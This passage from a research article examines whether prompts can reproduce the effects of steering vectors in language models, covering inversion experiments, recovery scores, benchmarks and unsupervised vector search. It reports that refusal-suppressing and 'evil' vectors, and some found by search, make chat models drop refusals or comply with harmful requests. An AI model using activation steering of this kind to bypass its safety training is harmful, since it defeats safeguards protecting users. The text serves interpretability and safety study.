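The second theorem assumes that the example prompts vary in length and that no position has the same token in all of them. Chat models break the second condition because they wrap every prompt in the same formatting tokens. The conclusion probably still holds, since the proof needs only one setting of the weights without a match, but the published version doesn't cover this case.

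The theorems also assume exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. At 16 bits per number, the smallest GPT-2 has at most about 10³⁷⁰⁰ possible states at one position. There are about 10⁴⁸⁰⁰ different prompts that fill its 1,024-token context, so some of them must share a state. For 50-token prompts, the possible states far outnumber the prompts, and an exact match by chance remains extremely unlikely.

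### Trying to invert steered activations

Mishra and colleagues tested the claim on three small chat models: Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They used one vector to suppress refusals and another to make the model "evil", each on 10 prompts.

They first tried SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. SipIt tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and repeats this for each later position. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a 10-token prompt requires at most a million trials, even though there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of that length.

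| Activations given to SipIt | Distance to the closest token's activation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | Near zero | Recovered the original prompt in all three models |
| Steered | Far from zero | Failed at the first token for every model and prompt |

When Mishra and colleagues accepted the closest token anyway, they usually got the original prompt back, with at most a few tokens changed. The model then gave its unsteered answer. A version of Llama with 4-bit weights behaved similarly.

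SipIt will recover the original prompt whenever steering shifts the activations by a small amount compared with the distances between different tokens' activations, however much the shift changes the model's answers. The activations came from the layer where the steering vector was added, so each steered activation was the ordinary one plus the same λv, where λ is the strength. Suppose three tokens have activations (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), and λv is (2, 1). Steering moves the first token's activation to (2, 1), which is still closest to (0, 0), at a distance of about 2.2, so SipIt still identifies the first token.

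SipIt also assumes that the replacement prompt is as long as the original, so they tried longer prompts. They put 1 to 64 examples, each a different question with a steered answer, before the test question and measured how close the test question's activations came to the steered ones. In Llama, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as they added more. Yet with 32 or 64 examples, the model often stopped refusing, as it did under the vector. The distance didn't fall in the other two models either, though it rose less.

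### The same behavior from a different state

The many-shot result is good evidence that a prompt and a vector can work differently inside the model. It also counts against using the theorems to call a target ineffable, because the prompts came closer to the steered behavior while their activations moved further from the steered ones. The test measured similarity in behavior only loosely, by looking for common refusal phrases. But Mishra and colleagues also had Llama copy a steered answer word for word from its prompt, and the activations still didn't match.

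Mishra and colleagues write in a figure caption that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". The theorems support this only if "behavior" means the exact internal state. A model's next-token probabilities change smoothly with its state, so a nearby state gives nearly the same probabilities. If "Ja" scores 2.00 points above "Yes" in one state and 1.98 points above it in another, the probability of "Ja" in a choice between the two words is 88.1% in the first state and 87.9% in the second. These are different states under the theorems, but no reader could tell them apart from the answers. The paper leaves the question of how close a prompt can come to a steered state for future work.

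The second theorem also applies to the German vector. No prompt can exactly reproduce the states it produces, yet a short text made Llama answer in German on nearly every question. Because the theorem holds even when a vector's target is easy to describe, it can't help us identify vectors whose targets are hard to describe.

Two instructions with the same meaning would also fail this test, because different prompts almost surely produce different states, and the differences can be large. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared a Llama model's activations under several differently worded instructions to flatter the user. From layer 10 onward, the activations under these instructions differed more from one another than from those produced by a steering method trained to imitate the instructions.

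The theorems do support Mishra and colleagues' main conclusion, which is about safety. If someone can make a model misbehave by editing its activations, it doesn't follow that a user could do the same with a prompt. Whether such a prompt exists has to be tested separately.

The limits of language can't explain some of their failed searches. They tried prefixes of 1 to 15 free vectors, which aren't words and aren't covered by the theorems, and these didn't reproduce the steered answers either. Akar found that free vectors worked well for German, so the search may have failed because of its objective, its length or the behavior it targeted.

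### Matching a prompt inside one attention head

A result from October 2026 connects prompts and vectors more closely, under narrower conditions. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, study a single attention head, a component that lets a token take in information from earlier ones. Each earlier token j has a value uⱼ and a weight aⱼ, and the head outputs the weighted average:

o = Σ aⱼuⱼ / Σ aⱼ

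Adding a token to the prompt adds one term to each sum. Steering an existing token changes its value and weight, and a suitable change can have the same effect as adding the token. Suppose the last token of a question has weight 1 and value 2, an added instruction has weight 3 and value 6, and everything else has total weight 4 and value 0. The output with the instruction is (1×2 + 3×6)/8 = 2.5. Without the instruction, steering the last token to weight 4 and value 5 also gives 4×5/8 = 2.5.

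Zhu and Zhu prove that, with all other states held fixed, such a vector exists if some change to the token alters its weight but not its value. The vector depends on which later token reads the context, but it is exact for a family of readers, and the error outside that family is at most proportional to the distance from it. Longer prompts are generally harder to match. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, the errors tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens.

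This doesn't contradict the non-surjectivity theorems, because two runs can share one head's output and still differ in their full states. It also doesn't show how to turn a vector into text, since Zhu and Zhu start with a known prompt and construct a vector to replace it. They say they have not established that prompting and steering are fully equivalent.

Their behavioral experiments are more useful here. Their Prefix Steering method applies an ordinary difference-in-means vector for only one or five tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering throughout the answer, with less damage to the model's other abilities. It even influenced how models formatted a final answer after long reasoning. A text may therefore be able to replace a vector without reproducing its effect at every token, so it is reasonable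 to search for a match only immediately before the answer, as Akar did.

One of the tasks also shows that an instruction can be less effective than a vector even when the behavior is easy to describe. Telling the models to put a mathematical answer in a box worked well, but telling them to give it in plain text worked less well than steering. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box their answers and that the plain-text instruction has to overcome this tendency.

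### Prompts act unevenly

A steering vector applies the same push at every token, which prompts normally don't do. Heyman and Vandeputte measured a prompt's effect by running the same answer through a model with and without the instruction that had produced it, then subtracting the activations at each token. The differences were large at some tokens and almost zero at others. With an instruction to flatter the user, they were large at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn toward or away from flattery.

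Their alternative, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), keeps one direction z but varies its strength according to the activation h:

h → h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

Training adjusts w, b and z to imitate the prompt. For example, the model receives a push of 2αz at the start of a sentence if w·h + b is 2 there, and no push in the middle of a word if w·h + b is −1 there. The table gives average scores for three traits (evil, flattery and hallucination) in Llama 3.2 3B, with each method's strength adjusted so that the answers were equally coherent.

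| Single-layer method | Trait score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-means vector, constant strength | 46.1 |
| Vector trained to match the prompt's activations, constant strength | 79.3 |
| PSR trained to match the prompt's activations | 91.1 |

Most of the improvement came from training the vector, and varying its strength added the rest. So part of the gap between a difference-in-means vector and a prompt comes from where each one acts, which has little to do with whether words can express the behavior.

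The mismatch also depends on the layer. At the layer where Heyman and Vandeputte added a constant vector, the steered activations were less like the prompted ones than unsteered activations were. They became more like the prompted ones in later layers, apparently because the model redistributed the vector's effect. The SipIt experiments compared states at the steering layer, where the effect of a constant vector may least resemble that of a prompt. A search that matches activations would probably work better at later layers.

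For some targets, it may be better to train on the prompted answers than to match activations. When Heyman and Vandeputte trained single-layer PSR to match the prompt's activations, Gemma 2 2B followed 39.0% of the formatting instructions. When they trained it to maximize the likelihood of the prompted answers, the model followed 54.9%, compared with 66.8% when given the prompt itself. For several kinds of instruction, training hardly improved the match in activations, which suggests that steering along one direction couldn't reproduce the prompt's effect.

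## Testing a description by using it as a prompt

A search for an equivalent instruction keeps a text because it works on the model, but the other methods produce texts that may only sound right and so need checking. A direct way to check a description is to put it in the unsteered model's prompt and measure how much of the steered behavior returns. This round-trip test applies equally to descriptions from a person, a verbalizer or a search.

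The test compares what the model writes, not its activations. Mishra and colleagues proved that almost surely no prompt can exactly match a steered model's activations. In this test the ordinary model reads the description, unlike in an autoencoder's reconstruction score.

### The recovery score

The researcher asks the same questions under three conditions and scores the answers for the behavior. B_base is the average score with neither the vector nor the description, B_steered is the average with the vector, and B_description is the average with the description in the prompt. The recovery score is

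R = (B_description − B_base) / (B_steered − B_base)

A description that changes nothing scores 0, and one that changes the behavior as much as the vector does scores 1. Suppose judges rate patience at 2 without steering, 8 with the vector and 6.5 with the description. Then R = 4.5/6 = 0.75. If the tolerance in the definition of ineffability is 1 point, a description has to reach a rating of 7, or R ≈ 0.83, so this one falls just short.

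Dividing by a small steered change makes the score unreliable. If the ratings of 100 answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, each average has a standard error of 0.2. Treating the three averages as independent, the standard error of R is roughly

SE(R) ≈ 0.2 × √(1 + R² + (1 − R)²) / (B_steered − B_base)

With R = 0.75, this is 0.04 for a steered change of 6 points, but 0.64 for a change of 0.4 points, which makes the result almost meaningless. The researcher should therefore confirm that the vector works before testing any description of it.

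Even a large average change can mislead, because steering affects some inputs much more than others, as Braun found. Suppose a vector raises patience from 2 to 8 on half the questions and does nothing on the rest, while a description raises it from 2 to 5 on all of them. Both averages are 5, so R is 1, even though the description doesn't match the vector on any question. Comparing the changes question by question would reveal the mismatch.

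### Questions, strength, wording and judge

The test questions should be new, because the description may have been fitted to the questions that a describer or a search used to produce it. They must also give the behavior a chance to appear.

The comparison should use the vector at the strength that scores highest while the output stays coherent. The description that scored 6.5 has a recovery of 0.75 if the steered score is 8 at that strength, but 2.25 if a weaker strength with a steered score of 4 is used instead. In *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried 14 strengths for each vector and picked the best one on five instructions. They then reported its score on five others, to avoid rewarding a strength that did well by luck.

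Steering with a single strength may still understate what the vector can do. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that steering is sensitive to the strength chosen, and that adding a vector at every token can damage the text at any strength. They trained the strength together with the direction and applied the vector to only a few tokens of the prompt, which worked better on the same benchmark. If a vector produces its behavior coherently only when applied this way, a test that steers every token would be too easy for the description to pass.

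Descriptions often need rewording before a model can act on them. For example, "The answers sound like a patient teacher" can become "Explain this as a patient teacher would." Trying several wordings is sensible, but the highest score is partly luck. If five wordings are equally good and each mean score has a standard error of 0.2 points, the highest mean will be about 0.23 points too high on average. Choosing the wording using half the questions and scoring it on the other half removes this bias.

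The judge should see the answers in random order without knowing which condition produced them. Some answers will reveal their condition, for example by opening with a promise to be patient, so the researcher should remove such remarks or ask the model not to comment on its instructions.

If nobody has described the target behavior, nobody can write the judge's scoring instructions either. One solution is to show the judge some of the builder's examples, with and without the behavior, and ask which group each new answer resembles. Another is to train a classifier on the examples. Both methods share a weakness with difference-in-means vectors. If the examples of patient answers were also longer than the others, the score will partly measure length.

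### What to compare the description with

A recovery of 0.75 means little without comparisons. The table gives imaginary results for the patience vector.

| Text in the prompt | Patience score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0 |
| None, with the vector added | 8.0 | 1 |
| Description under test | 6.5 | 0.75 |
| Builder's own description of the target | 7.4 | 0.90 |
| Description of a different vector | 2.6 | 0.10 |
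| Generic advice of equal length | 3.8 | 0.30 |

Generic advice, such as to read the question carefully and give a helpful answer, recovers 0.30 without mentioning patience, so 0.45 of the description's 0.75 comes from its content. Using another vector's description as the prompt tests whether the wording is so general that it would suit almost any vector, as "gives more thoughtful answers" would. If that prompt had recovered 0.70, we would have learned very little about this vector from the description under test.

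Prompting the model with the builder's own description shows how well a description can work for this model. If it recovers 0.90 and a verbalizer's description recovers 0.20, the target was describable and the verbalizer failed to describe it. Builders who worked only from examples may have no such description, but they can run the same comparison on other vectors whose targets are easy to state.

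*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) makes these comparisons with a soft prompt, a row of free vectors placed in the input, instead of a steering vector. The soft prompt was trained to make a student model behave like its teacher. Partway through training, it had closed 78% of the gap between the two models, compared with 2% for its random starting values. It also made the student more likely to write "But" and "Check", so it may only have meant "check your work". To test this, the researchers replaced it in turn with an instruction to question each intermediate result, a longer version that also asked for a second method and edge cases, and a neutral request to read the problem carefully. The longer version shows whether the short one failed for lack of detail, and the neutral request shows whether any instruction would have helped.

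Running the describing procedure with the vector switched off is also a useful check. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a model that accepts images described the objects it had to detect while a soft prompt was active, and a second step condensed the descriptions into an ordinary text prompt. This text did as well as a dedicated search for good prompts. But the same procedure did nearly as well without the soft prompt, which added only 0.3 points on average across 20 datasets, helping on some and hurting on others. Most of the benefit came from asking a model to write careful descriptions. Comparing the text only with an empty prompt would have made that benefit look like an effect of the soft prompt.

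### Why one score is not enough

A score for a single trait can be high even when the answers are bad. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), strong steering made a model follow an instruction to write in the present tense. The answer passed the automatic check, but the steering had distorted its meaning. In another case, the model began with "Hello" as required, but the rest of the answer got worse.

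Wu and colleagues address this by having a judge give each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the intended concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). They combine the three with a harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or 0 if any of them is 0. An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5. An answer that is full of the concept and perfectly fluent but ignores the question gets 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33.

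Vectors also have side effects that none of these scores measure. Hiramatsu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a happiness vector made a model comply with harmful requests, and a feature for awareness of gender bias increased age bias. The instruction "be happy" might fully reproduce the happiness without the compliance, in which case it would describe the target behavior well but not the vector's whole effect.

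To measure how incomplete, a researcher can score several traits and add up the squared differences. Suppose a vector changes patience by 3 units, length by 2 and refusals by 1, with each trait measured in standard deviations, and the description changes only patience, also by 3. Its recovery score for patience is 1, but the share of the vector's total change that it misses is

(0² + 2² + 1²) / (3² + 2² + 1²) = 5/14 ≈ 36%

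Measuring chosen traits can miss other differences between prompted and steered answers. A classifier trained to tell the two apart, then tested on new questions, can pick up some of these. If it does no better than chance, it has found no remaining difference. Higher accuracy is harder to interpret, because the classifier may be detecting only a stock phrase. Even two paraphrases of an instruction may produce distinguishable answers, so the accuracy for a pair of paraphrases provides a useful baseline. If a classifier separates answers to the two paraphrases 70% of the time and prompted answers from steered ones 72% of the time, the description is about as close to the vector as one paraphrase is to the other.

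### Plug-in evaluation

Hewitt and colleagues introduced the best-known published version of the test, plug-in evaluation, in October 2025. For each of the seven tokens they had trained in Gemma-3-4B-IT, they replaced the token in the prompt with the description from their questionnaire or one of Gemma's synonyms, then scored the answers to 100 new questions.

Their scores are divided by the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples, so 100% means matching the examples. The recovery score is instead divided by the effect of the thing described. The last column below shows the recovery score, calculated from the paper's raw scores.

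| Behavior | Trained token | Long description | First synonym | Description relative to token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 1.05 |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 1.04 |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Frequent "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 0.31 |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 0.97 |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 0.80 |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 1.23 |
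| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 0.91 |

These results are encouraging for descriptions of a few sentences, but a single word usually loses much of the behavior. Even the best synonym for each behavior closed only 39% of the gap on average. The test also used learned tokens, which enter the model at the input, as words do. They may therefore be easier to replace with words than a steering vector added at a middle layer.

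Scores above 100% also raise the average, which would be 78% if each behavior were capped at 100%. The 127% for wrong answers is especially dubious because that description called for random words or strings of characters and didn't mention false facts. A judge rating wrongness from 1 to 10 gave the resulting answers 9.3, compared with 7.6 for the training examples, presumably because gibberish is a very wrong answer to most questions. A classifier would probably have easily distinguished the gibberish from the training examples.

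The score also depends on the scale used. Gemma's normal answers averaged 787 words, the token for short answers cut them to 54, and the token's description cut them to 23. The description scores 1.04 relative to the token, even though its answers are less than half as long, because both lengths are small compared with 787. On a logarithmic scale, which compares proportions, it would score 1.33.

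### Two ratios that need their raw scores

The token for overusing "like" raised the word's share of Gemma's text from 0.3% to 9.3%, slightly above the 9.0% in the training examples. The description raised it to 3.1%. In an answer of 300 words, that is about 9 uses instead of 28. As plug-in scores, these are

(9.3 − 0.3) / (9.0 − 0.3) = 103% and (3.1 − 0.3) / (9.0 − 0.3) = 32%

A low score like this doesn't necessarily mean that the behavior is hard to put into words. The stronger model that wrote the training examples needed only the instruction to "use the word 'like' as much as possible." Gemma's final description begins by asking for a solitary, introspective and slightly awkward tone, then recommends short sentences and isolated thoughts. It mentions fillers such as "like" and "you know?" only after that, so the one useful instruction is mixed in with several irrelevant ones.

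We don't have Gemma's score when given the original instruction, so we can't be sure how much of the shortfall comes from the description and how much from Gemma's ability to follow any description of this behavior. Gemma may be part of the problem, because when Hewitt and colleagues put ten training examples in the prompt, it closed 13% of the gap for "like", while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, closed 140%. Testing the description on a second model would take little effort and help separate the two explanations.

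A description can get a high recovery score by matching a weak intervention, as happened with long answers. Gemma's answers averaged 778 words normally, 1,046 with the token and 1,061 with the description, while the training examples averaged 1,512. The description therefore recovers 1.05 of the token's effect, but both fall about 450 words short of the examples. A steering vector that barely produces its target can also lead to a misleadingly high score, so a recovery score should always appear beside the three averages used to calculate it, and beside the score of the builder's examples if there are any.

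### Words that work only on models

In the informal experiment that led Hewitt and colleagues to the rest of their study, Gemma gave "lack" as an odd synonym for its one-sentence token. Asking Gemma for a "lack" answer shortened its responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes 65% of the gap to the training examples. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no part in training the token, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. When asked for a "lack" answer about tiramisu, Gemma gave a recipe that consisted mostly of the ingredients and the word "Repeat".

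Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, which look odd or unrelated to people but consistently cause the behavior in models. Their scores for other synonyms of the same behavior are some evidence that not every strange noun before "answer" makes Gemma's responses short. "Record" left the average at 42.8 sentences and "citation" only lowered it to 37.1. But "text" lowered it to 17.7, even though it has little to do with brevity either. Testing a few dozen nouns that Gemma never gave as synonyms would show how unusual "lack" is.

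Words with the right meaning can also fail as prompts. Gemma gave "detailed" and "comprehensive" as synonyms for the token that lengthened its answers. Its answers averaged 733 words when asked for "a detailed answer" and 767 when asked for "a comprehensive answer", both slightly fewer than the 778 it wrote without either request. "Unrivaled" did make its answers more flattering, closing 25% of the gap.

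The paper is inconsistent about "nonfunctional", one of its more intuitive synonyms. According to the text, asking for "nonfunctional" answers caused *incorrect* answers and closed 45.9% of the gap, but the table of synonyms lists the word under *refusal*, with 44%. The raw scores in the appendix match the table, so refusal is probably right and the claim about incorrect answers is unreliable.

A description can pass the round-trip test while meaning nothing to people. To check for this, a researcher can show people one steered and one unsteered answer and ask which better fits the description. If they do no better than chance, the description controls the model's behavior without explaining it to them.

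### Why prompts do so well on AxBench

Comparisons between prompts and steering vectors usually favor prompts. The table below gives the average overall AxBench score, out of 2, for 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma 2 models.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and produce the concept | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.239 |
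| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

AxBench doesn't show that words can express anything a vector can, because it excludes targets that resist description. Every concept in it began as a written description, such as "references to islands and geographical locations". A language model wrote examples from the description, and the researchers built each vector from 144 examples, half of them without the concept. For the prompts, a language model turned the same description into an instruction. The prompts therefore came directly from the target description, while the vectors came only from examples.

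The concepts are also easy ones, such as "mentions islands," which is a simpler request than most descriptions of good teaching. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from automatically written labels for sparse-autoencoder features, which they say lean toward particular tokens and miss higher-level abstractions.

This makes AxBench a good source for the comparison with a builder's own description. Hewitt and colleagues trained tokens for five of its concepts in Gemma 3. On the overall score, the tokens averaged 1.79, answers prompted with the original descriptions averaged 1.82, and answers without the concept averaged 0.11. The original descriptions worked as well as the tokens, so if Gemma's own account of one of these tokens failed, the account would be at fault.

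Steering can beat prompting even when the target behavior is easy to describe. Heyman and Vandeputte reported in 2026 that steering still often does worse than prompting, but the result depends on the behavior. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering raised hallucination scores over 60 points higher than prompting did, and it also clearly beat prompting on power-seeking and flattery. For roles such as a doctor or Marie Curie, it did 40 to 60 points worse. "Make up facts" is a clear instruction, but it probably did poorly because training has taught models to resist it, whereas a vector can bypass that resistance. Even an accurate description of such a behavior would therefore get a low recovery score.

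### Round trips on steering vectors

Most research on prompts and vectors starts from text. AxBench builds vectors from descriptions, and Heyman and Vandeputte train vectors to imitate prompts. No published study appears to obtain a description of an ordinary steering vector, give that description to the unsteered model and report a recovery score with the comparisons above.

Some experiments come close to testing a description by using it as a prompt. Akar found texts that reproduced a German vector almost perfectly, but the texts don't describe anything. Hiramatsu and colleagues had descriptions and checked whether the steered answers fitted them. That doesn't show whether a description would make an unsteered model write such answers. For example, "sounds clinical" might fit every answer under a biomedical vector but, used as a prompt, fail to make a model talk about mice and immune responses.

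The experiment on Qwen's "evil" and sycophancy vectors in the LessWrong post *We're talking past our models* comes closest to a round trip. The researcher wrote prompts from Qwen's descriptions, "dread" and "warmth", and scored the answers. But the results can't serve as recovery scores, because both prompts included an instruction to *avoid* the original trait.

The post also gives no trait score for Qwen's normal, unsteered answers, so the share of the vector's effect that the prompt reproduced is unknown. Answers scored 55.37 for sycophancy with the warm prompt and 89.13 with the vector. If Qwen's normal score were 10, the prompt would have reproduced 57% of the vector's effect, but if it were 40, only 31%.

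The missing test would be simple to run. The researcher could give Qwen the summary of its own description, including the dread and traces of evil, without forbidding anything, and score the answers for evil, dread and coherence. The natural comparisons are a plain instruction to be evil, the summary for the sycophancy token and a generic prompt of the same length. If the dread summary reproduced most of the evil, the claim that dread lies behind it would be much stronger. If it produced gloomy but harmless answers and the plain instruction reproduced the rest of the steered behavior, "dread" would describe only part of what the vector does. Asking 100 questions under each of eight conditions (three wordings of the summary, the three comparison prompts, steering and no steering) would take 800 answers from a small model.

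## Naming behaviors found without a target

Researchers chose the names "evil" and "sycophancy" before building those vectors, so a describer could have guessed the right name from knowing what researchers like to study. Researchers can also search for vectors without having a behavior in mind. They look for directions that have an unusually large effect inside the model, then steer with each one and read the model's answers to find out what it does.

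### Searching for large effects

Mack and Turner (2024) introduced this kind of search in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. They add a vector v at an early layer and adjust it by gradient ascent so that the activations at a later layer change as much as possible. For one prompt, the simplest version is

maximize over v: Σₜ ‖aₜ(v) − aₜ(0)‖², subject to ‖v‖ = R and v·vⱼ = 0 for every earlier vector vⱼ

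Here aₜ(v) is the later layer's activation at token t with v added, and aₜ(0) is the same activation without it. The first condition fixes the vector's length, since a vector could otherwise score higher just by being longer. The second keeps each new vector at a right angle to those already found. It is optional, because different random starting points can also lead to different vectors.

Suppose the layers in between turn a change of (x, y) into (3x, 0.5y). With R = 2, the vector (2, 0) changes the later layer by 6 and (0, 2) changes it by 1, so the search finds (2, 0) first. The second condition then leaves only (0, 2), which does very little. A long list of vectors is therefore likely to include some with no interesting effect.

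Mack and Turner found that a steering vector had no effect when its length, R, was small and made the text incoherent when R was large, but in most of their examples an intermediate value gave fluent and varied answers. Random vectors of the same length usually left the model's normal answer unchanged or only reworded it. Mack and Turner infer that if a vector has an unusually large effect for its length, later layers must use its direction.

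### Faster searches

A later method called power steering replaces the search with a linear approximation. It uses the Jacobian J, a matrix that relates small changes at the early layer to the changes they cause at the later one:

maximize over v: ‖Jv‖, subject to ‖v‖ = 1

The answer is the top right singular vector of J. Computing all of J would be expensive, but one can find this vector by starting anywhere and repeating

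v ← JᵀJv / ‖JᵀJv‖

In the example above, JᵀJ multiplies x by 9 and y by 0.25. If x and y start equal, y is 1/36 of x after one step and about 1/1,300 after two.

The approximation is accurate only near zero. For example, a component that outputs max(0, x − 1) has zero slope at x = 0, so it doesn't show up in the Jacobian, even though a push of 3 would make it output 2. Power steering still did about as well as Mack and Turner's search on multiple-choice questions about whether a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model would accept being changed or shut down.

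Mack's follow-up, *Deep Causal Transcoding*, keeps the nonlinear effects and finds many vectors at once. It approximates the change Δ at the later layer with a small network:

Δ(Rv) ≈ Σⱼ αⱼ σ(vⱼ·v) uⱼ

Each vⱼ is a direction to steer with, uⱼ is the direction in which the later layer's activations then move, and αⱼ is the strength of the connection. The best version used σ(x) = exp(x) − 1. In each round, training makes the vⱼ orthogonal and then updates them all together, so they don't all converge on the strongest effect. Unlike a Jacobian's singular vectors, the final vⱼ don't have to be orthogonal, which matters because the directions a model uses need not be orthogonal either. Mack had the impression, which he did not quantify, that a fast approximation based on the Jacobian missed many of the more interesting vectors.

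| Method | Vectors found together | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original search | 1 | Up to 100–1,000 optimization steps per vector |
| Power steering | 12 for each pair of layers | About 15 passes per pair, or 30 minutes on eight A100 GPUs to map an 8-billion-parameter model |
| Deep causal transcoding | 512 | About 10 rounds, or 30 seconds on one H100 GPU for a 7-billion-parameter model and one prompt |

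Mack reports that generating steered answers has become the bottleneck. Someone then has to read those answers, and nobody will read hundreds of sets carefully.

### From one answer to a name

Mack and Turner trained 32 orthogonal vectors for their largest model, Qwen-14B-Chat, on a single question that the model normally refuses to answer. One vector made it answer as if the question were about Minecraft, a video game about mining and building, and the answer mentioned the game by name. Another answer didn't name a game but called for "a DC 15 Dexterity check", which Mack and Turner recognized as the language of Dungeons & Dragons, a tabletop role-playing game.

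They then tested the vectors on new questions. With the Minecraft vector, the model advised taming a cat with raw fish and mining diamonds with a pickaxe. With the Dungeons & Dragons vector, it made diamond mining depend on a skill check. When asked whether there was a diamond in the box, the unsteered model replied that it knew nothing about a box, while the steered model answered yes and valued the diamond at 10 gold pieces.

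The other well-known example comes from Qwen-1.8B, a smaller model that had not been trained as a chat assistant. The prompt contained one arithmetic problem answered without any working, followed by a second problem, which was to find a × b given a = 5 + 6 and b = 2 + 7. The unsteered model copied the format, answered immediately, and got only 11% of similar problems right. Of 32 vectors, 7 made the model write out intermediate steps (chain-of-thought reasoning), and one of those seven raised accuracy to 63%.

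That vector's effect varied between problems. On the training problem, the model first repeated 80, the answer to the previous problem, and then wrote an explanation that reached the correct answer, 99. On another problem, it put the whole calculation on one line. "Chain of thought" fits both answers, but someone who had read only the first could just as reasonably have named the behavior "gives a wrong answer and then corrects it."

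### What the lack of a target adds

A vector built from examples can get an accurate-sounding name from its target even if it does something else, as the failed teacher vector did. A vector found without a target can't get its name this way, because there are no examples of a wanted behavior and no instruction that produced them. If its name predicts how the model will answer new questions, the name must describe at least part of the vector's effect. Unlike AxBench, the search also doesn't favor behaviors that someone has already described.

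People who name these behaviors still have expectations. Mack and Turner present the arithmetic experiment as a way to discover chain-of-thought reasoning without already knowing about it, but they did know about it and chose a prompt that suppressed it. They also already knew Minecraft and Dungeons & Dragons. If a behavior were unlike anything they knew, people reading the model's answers might find them merely odd and move on to the next vector.

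The earlier definition of ineffability depends on how strongly a target behavior appears. Without a target, the researcher has to define the behavior by the steering vector's effect. One way is to train a classifier to distinguish steered answers from unsteered ones, then use it to score the answers the model gives when prompted with the behavior's name.

### Names that are too narrow

The Dungeons & Dragons vector probably has the wrong name. When Mack and Turner asked the steered model how to become invisible, it gave advice for Dungeons & Dragons and three other role-playing games, Pathfinder, Shadowrun and Cyberpunk. Yet they write that the model always answers in the context of Dungeons & Dragons. "Tabletop role-playing games" would fit all the answers they show.

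The Minecraft name fits better, but the evidence for it is thin. It held on all four new questions. Even if those had been a random sample, the name could still fail on more than half of such questions. A name that fits only 47% of them would pass all four 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Thirty successes in a row would raise that 47% lower limit to about 90%. But instead of sampling at random, Mack and Turner chose questions about cats, wolves and diamonds that would mean something different in Minecraft, so we don't know what the vector does to questions on unrelated topics, such as taxes. In a rough repeat with a corrected chat format, one of the first four vectors again produced Minecraft answers, which makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke.

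The power-steering experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a newer base model, show how a wider set of tests can change the name given to a behavior. Two vectors made the model work through the same kind of arithmetic step by step.

| Task | No vector | First vector | Second vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems like the training prompt | 7.5% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Problems with three variables | 6.2% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
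| Easy word problems | 96.0% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Hard word problems | 79.0% | 68.0% | 54.0% |

The vectors lowered the model's scores on hard word problems, which would be surprising if they simply made it reason more carefully. The steering strength may have caused the drop, since the researcher had tuned it for the other format. When asked directly, the unsteered model could already multiply the numbers correctly 97.5% of the time. The researcher therefore suggests that the vectors may mainly help the model handle the "a = 5 + 6" notation, a much narrower effect than the name "chain of thought" implies.

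The second vector may also have a broader effect that the name misses. The model's activations contained about 2.2 times as much of the vector's direction as of a random direction on ordinary arithmetic prompts, and 5.4 times as much on prompts with no mathematics. The researcher interprets this as a general question-answering mode. A name based on the same few arithmetic answers could therefore be too broad in one respect and too narrow in another.

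### Which effects get reported

Mack and Turner found only 4 of the 32 vectors from Qwen-14B-Chat interesting enough to discuss individually, and two of those were the game vectors. They did not name the other 28 (88%), and they said that most of the 32 only made the model rephrase its normal refusal. In the arithmetic experiment, 25 of 32 vectors (78%) did not produce chain-of-thought reasoning, and Mack and Turner did not name these either.

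We can't treat these percentages as rates of indescribable behavior. Some of the unnamed vectors may have done nothing, and others may have changed the tone or level of detail in ways a closer comparison would have revealed. "Rephrasing" could include a real change of style that someone skimming for surprises wouldn't notice. *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) searches specifically for stylistic directions without supervision, and these directions seem a good place to look for effects that are hard to name.

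The same selection appears in the power-steering work. It examined answers only for layer pairs where at least one vector changed the next-token probabilities by more than a set threshold, and it tested each vector in only one direction, although subtracting a vector can have a different effect from adding it. One prompt asked for a letter from a Victorian lighthouse keeper to his estranged daughter. Most vectors changed the letter's tone, diction or formatting, but the one described in detail made the model refuse to write it. A refusal is easier to spot and name than a slight change in the kind of melancholy a letter expresses.

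*Deep Causal Transcoding* describes a "music theory" vector that made a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model explain "identity theft" as playing the melody of one song over the chords of another. The name fits well, but Mack says he cherry-picked the example. For most of his tests, he ranked the 512 vectors by how strongly they produced a behavior he already had in mind. This finds the behavior efficiently, but it requires choosing a target in advance, which the search was supposed to avoid.

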